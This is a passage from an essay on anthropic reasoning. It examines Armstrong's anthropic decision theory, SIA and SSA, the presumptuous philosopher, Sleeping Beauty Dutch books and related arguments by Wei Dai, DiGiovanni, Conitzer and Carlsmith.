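Manfred objected more broadly that an agent who follows ADT with "selfish" preferences does not always maximise its own expected pleasure. In his example, a winning bet on tails in the incubator earns a candy bar, and an outsider gives heads and tails equal probability in both versions of the problem. In the first version, you have a 1/3 chance of being each of the three possible people, so you maximise your expected candy by paying up to 2/3 of a bar for the bet. In the second, you have a 1/2 chance of being the person after heads and a 1/4 chance of being each person after tails, so you should pay up to 1/2. Armstrong's selfish agent ignores these probabilities and pays up to 1/2 in both versions, which is too little in the first. If it added the utilities instead of averaging them, it would pay up to 2/3 in both, which is too much in the second.

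Armstrong replied that Manfred had not fully specified the problems. The two versions use the probabilities that SIA and SSA give for the *same* incubator, and Manfred had not said what else was different. Manfred had suggested that the experimenters could shift the probabilities by stopping some runs, but he withdrew the idea because an outsider would notice that too. ADT can take account of anything an outsider could notice.

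This answers the charge that ADT overlooks a difference between two situations, since Manfred never described such a difference. It does not help a thirder who has independent reasons for her credence of 2/3 in tails. By her own estimate, she loses expected candy if she refuses to pay more than half a bar. Armstrong can get the price she wants by describing her as physically selfish, but she may say she has no special view about worlds without her and just thinks tails is more likely.

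### Would a selfish agent want to stay selfish?

Wei Dai wrote *Where do selfish values come from?* after Armstrong's paper got him thinking about selfishness. He uses ideas from AI design to ask how an agent could be selfish, and considers three designs. An agent could value its own perceptions, such as feelings of pleasure. It could have fixed preferences about the world that include a detailed description of the individual it should favour. Or it could start by caring about everyone and, with each observation, stop caring about anyone who has not made the same one.

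Agents that value only their own perceptions would want to change themselves before being copied. Suppose that you are about to be copied, and that one copy will then choose between one unit of pleasure for itself and two for the other. Before the copying, you want it to choose the two units, since either copy could be your future. But if the copy values only its own perceptions, it will take the one unit for itself.

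The agent whose concern narrows has a similar problem. In Wei Dai's test, a reliable predictor tosses a coin. If the coin lands tails, the predictor asks you for money. If it lands heads, the predictor pays you a larger sum, provided it expects that you would have handed over the money after tails. Before the toss, both agents would want to be the kind that pays, but after tails both refuse, because they no longer care about the version of themselves that would have benefited.

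Fixed preferences avoid this conflict, but Wei Dai points out that people are not born with descriptions of themselves in their brains. A commenter suggested that a pointer would do instead, just as a memory address refers to whatever a particular computer has stored there. An agent whose concern narrows could also freeze its current values, or decide that the narrowing was a mistake and undo it. If it restored the concern it had before its first observation, it would no longer be selfish.

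Armstrong likewise says in a note that selfishness is "not a stable concept", because agents who can change their definition of it will have a motive to do so. An egoist who expected to be copied would want the copies to care about one another. If all N philosophers were copies of such an egoist, they would bet as altruists, and their odds would depend on whether the egoist had wanted them to add up their welfare or average it. Bostrom's philosophers are not copies of such a person, so a selfish one must decide for himself whether the person who might have existed in his place counts as him.

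## Does settling the bet settle what the philosopher should believe?

Armstrong's altruistic philosopher stakes almost £1 on a large universe while thinking it no more likely than a small one. Anyone who wants to know how big the universe is may feel that Armstrong has changed the subject, which he did deliberately. In February 2011 he wrote that asking about probabilities independently of decisions was meaningless in such cases, and in his 2017 paper he still calls probability "the wrong tool". Part of his case rests on the problems that can arise when people who share a goal update on what they learn, even when no copies are involved.

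### Ten people and a coin

In the same paper, Armstrong describes ADT as "nothing but the Anthropic version" of updateless decision theory. Wei Dai lists the presumptuous philosopher among the problems that motivated that theory. The LessWrong post *SUDT* sets out a simple form of updateless reasoning. You list the possible worlds with their prior probabilities, and the situations in which you might have to act. You then choose the policy, meaning an action for each situation, with the highest expected utility under those probabilities. When you observe something, you take the action you chose for that situation, without updating the probabilities.

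A LessWrong user called Psy-Kosh devised an example in which this matters, and *Solve Psy-kosh's non-anthropic problem* restates it. Ten people who want to raise money for a charity go into separate rooms, and an organiser tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he makes one of them, picked at random, a "decider". If it lands tails, he makes nine deciders. Each person learns only whether he is a decider, and each decider says "yea" or "nay". If all the deciders say "yea", the charity gets $1,000 after tails but $100 after heads. If they all say "nay", it gets $700 either way. If they disagree, it gets nothing.

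Beforehand, the group calculates that "yea" is worth ½ · 1,000 + ½ · 100 = $550 on average, so they agree on "nay". Then one of them learns that he is a decider. He had a 90% chance of being one after tails and a 10% chance after heads, so he should now think tails 90% likely. Assuming the other deciders will choose as he does, he values "yea" at 0.9 · 1,000 + 0.1 · 100 = $910 and changes his mind. The other deciders reason the same way, so the charity receives $550 on average.

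The 90% is correct. All ten people exist whatever the coin does, and the decider has learned an ordinary fact. One commenter imagines giving the deciders rocks and letting an outsider choose for the group after opening one door at random. If she finds a rock, tails is 90% likely and "yea" really is worth $910 on average. But she can say "nay" when she finds no rock. The group always contains at least one decider, so if deciders say "yea", the group says "yea" every time.

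The decider mistakenly credits himself with the whole donation, although eight other people can do the same after tails. Another commenter divides the donation equally among the deciders. "Yea" is then worth 0.9 · 1,000/9 + 0.1 · 100 = $110 to each decider, and "nay" is worth 0.9 · 700/9 + 0.1 · 700 = $140. The ratio is the same as that of $550 to $700, so he can believe that tails is 90% likely and still say "nay".

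The better policy here also depends on what people value. Armstrong pointed out in 2011 that "yea" is better if people care about the donation only when they are deciders. Each person then expects ½ · 0.9 · 1,000 + ½ · 0.1 · 100 = $455 from "yea" and $350 from "nay", which are half of $910 and $700.

### Counting the copies twice

A total utilitarian philosopher makes the decider's mistake if he first updates by SIA and then counts the linked purchases as well. SIA gives the large universe a probability of N/(N + 1), and N philosophers win there together, so he breaks even when

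(1/(N + 1))(−x) + (N/(N + 1)) · N(1 − x) = 0, so x = N²/(N² + 1).

His odds are N² to 1, or 10⁴⁸ to 1. Suppose the coupon costs £1 minus 10⁻³⁰ of a pound. He and every other philosopher will buy it. If the universe is large, their combined winnings are a millionth of a pound, and if it is small, the only philosopher loses a pound. An outsider who wished them well and thought the two universes equally likely would want them all to refuse.

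If Sleeping Beauty updates to a 1/3 probability of heads and also counts the payoffs from both wakings, she bets at odds of 4 to 1 on tails, as if heads had a probability of 1/5. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith calls her a "fifth-er". DiGiovanni (2024) describes a Dutch book against her, taken from Briggs, in *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*. On Sunday she accepts a bet that wins $15 on heads and loses $15 on tails. At each waking she can take another that loses $20 on heads and wins $5 on tails. She values the second bet at ⅓ · (−20) + ⅔ · (2 · 5) = 0, so a few extra cents will persuade her to take it. She then loses about $5 whichever way the coin lands.

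This can happen even when the number of observers is known. In an example of Paul Christiano's, which DiGiovanni also discusses, you think a mathematical statement is 50% likely to be true, and a calculator that is right 99% of the time outputs "true". You should now bet on the statement at 99 to 1. But suppose the universe contains many copies of you, each with a calculator, and you care about your combined winnings. If the statement is true, 99% of the copies see the same result as you, and if it is false, 1% do. Someone who updates to 99 to 1 and then also weights each outcome by the share of copies that see this result bets at 9,801 to 1, as if 99.99% sure, and so would risk $1,000 to win $1. Before the calculators are used, this policy has an expected value of ½ · 0.99 · 1 − ½ · 0.01 · 1,000, a loss of about $4.50 per copy.

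The philosopher must also take care not to use the same evidence twice when every philosopher runs an experiment and his own result favours the small universe by 1,000 to 1. He can update on the result and count all N philosophers, or leave the odds even and count only those who would see that result. Either method gives odds of 10²¹ to 1 on the large universe. If he updates and also counts only those who would see his result, he bets at only 10¹⁸ to 1.

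### Two ways to count once

For a total utilitarian philosopher who has seen no experiment, there are four combinations:

| Credence in the large universe | Ignores linked decisions | Counts linked decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at 1/2 | 1 to 1 | N to 1 |
| Updates by SIA | N to 1 | N² to 1 |

ADT gives odds of N to 1 by keeping the credence at 1/2 and counting the links. A causal decision theorist who believes SIA gets the same odds by updating and ignoring the links. Armstrong concludes that we can't work out either an agent's anthropic probabilities or its decision theory from its actions alone.

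*Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026) defends halfers against Hitchcock's Dutch book. A halfer who realises that she will make the same choice at both wakings values the waking bet at ½ · 10 − ½ · 20 = −$5 and refuses it. The paper follows Briggs in holding that the Dutch book works only on a halfer who is also a causal decision theorist, and argues that causal decision theory is unsuitable for the problem.

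However, counting the links doesn't protect her from every Dutch book. Evidential decision theorists treat their own choice as evidence of what their copies will choose. In Vincent Conitzer's *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* (2017), such an agent can plausibly expect to make the same decision at wakings where she has different evidence. DiGiovanni explains that she can then lose money for certain, even if she updates only by ruling out worlds in which nobody has her evidence.

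Other results support updating and ignoring the links. In *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?*, Conitzer (2015) proves that a thirder who is a causal decision theorist always maximises her expected total payout, as judged in advance, if the payoffs from her separate decisions add up. The philosophers' coupons meet this condition. A halfer who ignores the links sometimes does worse.

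*Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) starts from a broader result that Piccione and Rubinstein published in 1997. If the only linked decisions are those of exact copies, a causal decision theorist with SIA's credences can always settle on the policy that looks best in advance, because she has no reason to depart from it at any single decision. Cooper and colleagues extend this to agents whose decisions match only roughly, by having each agent give some credence to being a simulation that helps determine what the others do. The extension can fail when a tiny change in one agent's policy makes another's change abruptly.

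A causal decision theorist can also settle on a bad policy. Conitzer describes a game with no coin, in which Beauty wakes three times and presses a left or right button each time. She gets $200 if she never presses right, $300 if she presses it once, nothing if she presses it twice and $100 if she presses it all three times. If she expects to press right every time, switching to left once would leave her with nothing, so she keeps pressing right and collects $100. If she instead pressed right with a probability of about 15% each time, she would earn about $221 on average, and she would have no reason to depart from that policy either. In an example from Cooper and colleagues, a causal decision theorist could settle on any of three policies, including the worst one available.

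Conitzer then adds a coin that lands heads 99% of the time. After heads, Beauty plays the same game, and after tails she gets $100 each time she presses left. If she knows the bias, she still presses right. If she mistakenly thinks the coin lands tails 99% of the time, she presses left and earns more on average, but she is still wrong about the coin. This is a good reason not to choose beliefs by their payouts. Conitzer doesn't think his own result about adding payoffs necessarily settles the dispute in favour of thirders.

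The philosopher's bets are also a poor guide to his beliefs. If he is an average utilitarian who averages over philosophers alone, believes SIA and ignores the links, he is almost certain that the universe is large. But his own purchase would barely raise the average there, so he pays up to 50p, the same as under ADT with even credences. If he is psychologically selfish, his belief does change the price. He pays 50p under ADT and almost £1 if he believes SIA, and he shares no goal with the others by which to judge which price is right.

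### The case for updating anyway

DiGiovanni defends agents who update by SIA and also take linked decisions into account. If Beauty can commit on Sunday to refusing the second of Briggs's two bets, he argues, she will do so, because she will see that the two together lose money. If she can't, she has already made the first bet when she wakes, and the second is a good one by her own estimate. She is no longer choosing from Sunday's point of view, the only one from which the loss is certain.

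The philosophers never had such a point of view, so this defence allows them to bet at 10⁴⁸ to 1. Armstrong rules out that bet because he holds that how a problem came about is irrelevant. The disagreement is over whether a plan can bind people who were never in a position to make it.

DiGiovanni's argument about belief is more persuasive. The double count is a problem only for people who count linked decisions and care about one another's winnings. A philosopher who gave up SIA for that reason should take it back if he became selfish or adopted causal decision theory. His estimate of the size of the universe would then depend on his ethics and his decision theory, which DiGiovanni calls "bizarrely ad hoc". DiGiovanni also asks why people who judge prior probabilities by epistemic virtues such as simplicity should ignore such virtues when they judge updating rules. But he doesn't claim to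 have proved SIA. He thinks SIA depends on whether you were more likely to exist in a world with more observers, and he has some sympathy with people who say you were not.

His defence is less convincing as a guide to action. Suppose someone has $10 for charity and could spend it on a lottery ticket with a 1% chance of winning $100. He plans to buy the ticket and, if he wins, make 1,000 copies of himself in exactly his present state of mind. The expected number of people in that state is 0.01 · 1,001 + 0.99 · 1 = 11, of whom 10.01 are in the world where the ticket wins. If he treats his plan as evidence and updates by SIA, he is 91% confident of winning and values the ticket at $91, although it is worth only $1. Committing himself beforehand does not help, because the plan is already a commitment.

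In his doctoral thesis, *A Stranger Priority?*, Carlsmith (2022) argues that SIA is better than SSA and that the presumptuous philosopher is a bullet "we should consider biting". He compares it to the "repugnant conclusion" in population ethics, the claim that a huge population of lives barely worth living can be better than a smaller one of excellent lives. Some philosophers accept that conclusion because the theories that avoid it seem worse to them.

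Carlsmith also doubts that betting can decide the matter. An altruistic halfer who might have to bet twice will demand $20 on heads for every $10 she risks on tails. She can do this and still expect, as she leaves the room, to find heads half the time. He thinks you can act on a plan without adopting a belief to match. He questions whether anyone can assign the probabilities that Armstrong's planner needs for the different worlds without first answering some anthropic questions.

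One of Carlsmith's reasons for accepting SIA doesn't depend on bets. Suppose that Beauty wakes on both days however the coin lands, but hears a bell if it is Tuesday and the coin landed heads. Before she listens for the bell, she should give each of the four possible wakings a probability of 1/4. If she hears nothing, she can rule out the Tuesday waking after heads, and the probability of heads falls to 1/3. The same argument applies to the philosopher. Suppose that both universes contain N philosophers, and that all but one of those in the small universe hear a bell. A philosopher who hears nothing should favour the large universe by N to 1, and even Bostrom could accept that. The original story differs only in that the people who would have heard the bell don't exist.

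### Is existence ordinary evidence?

In 2021 Armstrong argued that this difference doesn't matter, provided that nobody has an exact duplicate. Suppose you have come through a wood by one of two roads and learn that somebody had tampered with one of them. You infer it was the other road, whether the tampering was a bomb that would have killed you, a barrier that would have turned you back, or bright pink paint that you would have remembered. Armstrong concludes that a world in which you would be dead counts in the same way as one in which you would have seen something else, and he extends the argument back to the origin of life. You multiply each theory's prior probability by the chance it gives of your existing, and then rescale. Without duplicates, this is SIA. *SIA Is Just Being a Bayesian About the Fact That One Exists* also equates SIA with this update.

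On this account, the number of observers matters only if it changes your own chance of existing. In one of Armstrong's examples, there are a trillion planets, and you start out undecided between life on all of them and life on just one, which could be any of the trillion. Finding yourself on a particular planet favours life everywhere by a trillion to one. But if each planet independently has a 50% chance of life, finding yourself on one raises the expected number of planets with life by only a half. Armstrong says the presumptuous philosopher is wrong to compare theories by their number of observers alone.

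How much this helps against Bostrom's philosopher depends on how likely any observer was to be exactly him, with all his memories. Suppose, using Armstrong's figures, that the small universe has 10¹² observers and the large one has 10³⁶, and that each observer has a 10⁻⁵⁰ chance of being him. His chance of existing is 10⁻³⁸ in the small universe and 10⁻¹⁴ in the large one, so he is right to favour the large universe by 10²⁴ to 1. If the extra observers were all creatures that could not have been him, the odds would be even. They would also be even if each observer's chance were one in a million, because both universes would almost certainly contain somebody exactly like him. But he would then have duplicates, and Armstrong's argument for equating this update with SIA would no longer apply.

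Armstrong's version of the story has the same complication. If its philosophers are exact copies, both universes are certain to contain one, so his existence favours neither. SIA reaches odds of N to 1 by giving him a separate chance of existing as each copy. Armstrong suggests getting the same result from future observations, which will soon make the copies different. If every philosopher tosses a coin 200 times, any particular sequence is 10²⁴ times as likely to turn up somewhere in the large universe as in the small one. But a philosopher who started at 1/2 would know before the first toss that any sequence would leave him almost certain that the universe was large. Armstrong had raised this objection in 2011 against Radford Neal's "full non-indexical conditioning", which updates on the fact that someone with your exact memories exists. A believer in SIA avoids the problem by being almost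 certain from the start.

The 2021 argument largely fits the ADT paper, because it excludes cases like Sleeping Beauty. Suppose a selfish bettor has no possible duplicates, and let q₁ and q₂ be his chances of existing in the small and large universes. Under ADT, he values his coupon at the x that solves ½q₁(−x) + ½q₂(1 − x) = 0, which gives odds of q₂ to q₁, the same as updating on his existence. The two kinds of selfishness agree here because nobody identical could take his place. The argument is harder to apply to the philosopher's claim, which is about the size of the whole universe. Armstrong limits the argument to regions too small to contain duplicates, such as the observable universe, since an infinite universe would hold infinitely many copies of everyone.

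Brewer and colleagues also count existence as evidence, but they multiply the chance that you exist by the chance that you would be the one selected from everyone in your reference class. For the philosopher, the first chance is 10²⁴ times greater in the large universe and the second is 10²⁴ times smaller, so he stays at 1/2. To justify including the second chance, they imagine a professor writing a program that draws conclusions from its user's memories. If the universe holds N observers, the professor cannot predict which of them is using the program. The example assumes one user however many observers there are. If every observer ran the program, the large universe would contain 10²⁴ times as many runs, and nearly all runs in a long series of universes would be in large ones.

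This is the old choice between counting worlds and counting observers. Long-run frequencies and Dutch books don't settle it, which is why Armstrong calls probability the wrong tool. He adds that ADT can be written with various probability assignments, so none is fundamental, and that humans had no evolutionary reason to develop sound intuitions about duplication. He makes a good case that no bet can force the philosopher to choose between 1/2 and near-certainty. That doesn't mean there is no choice to make, since the universe has a definite size and the philosopher can still wonder what it is.
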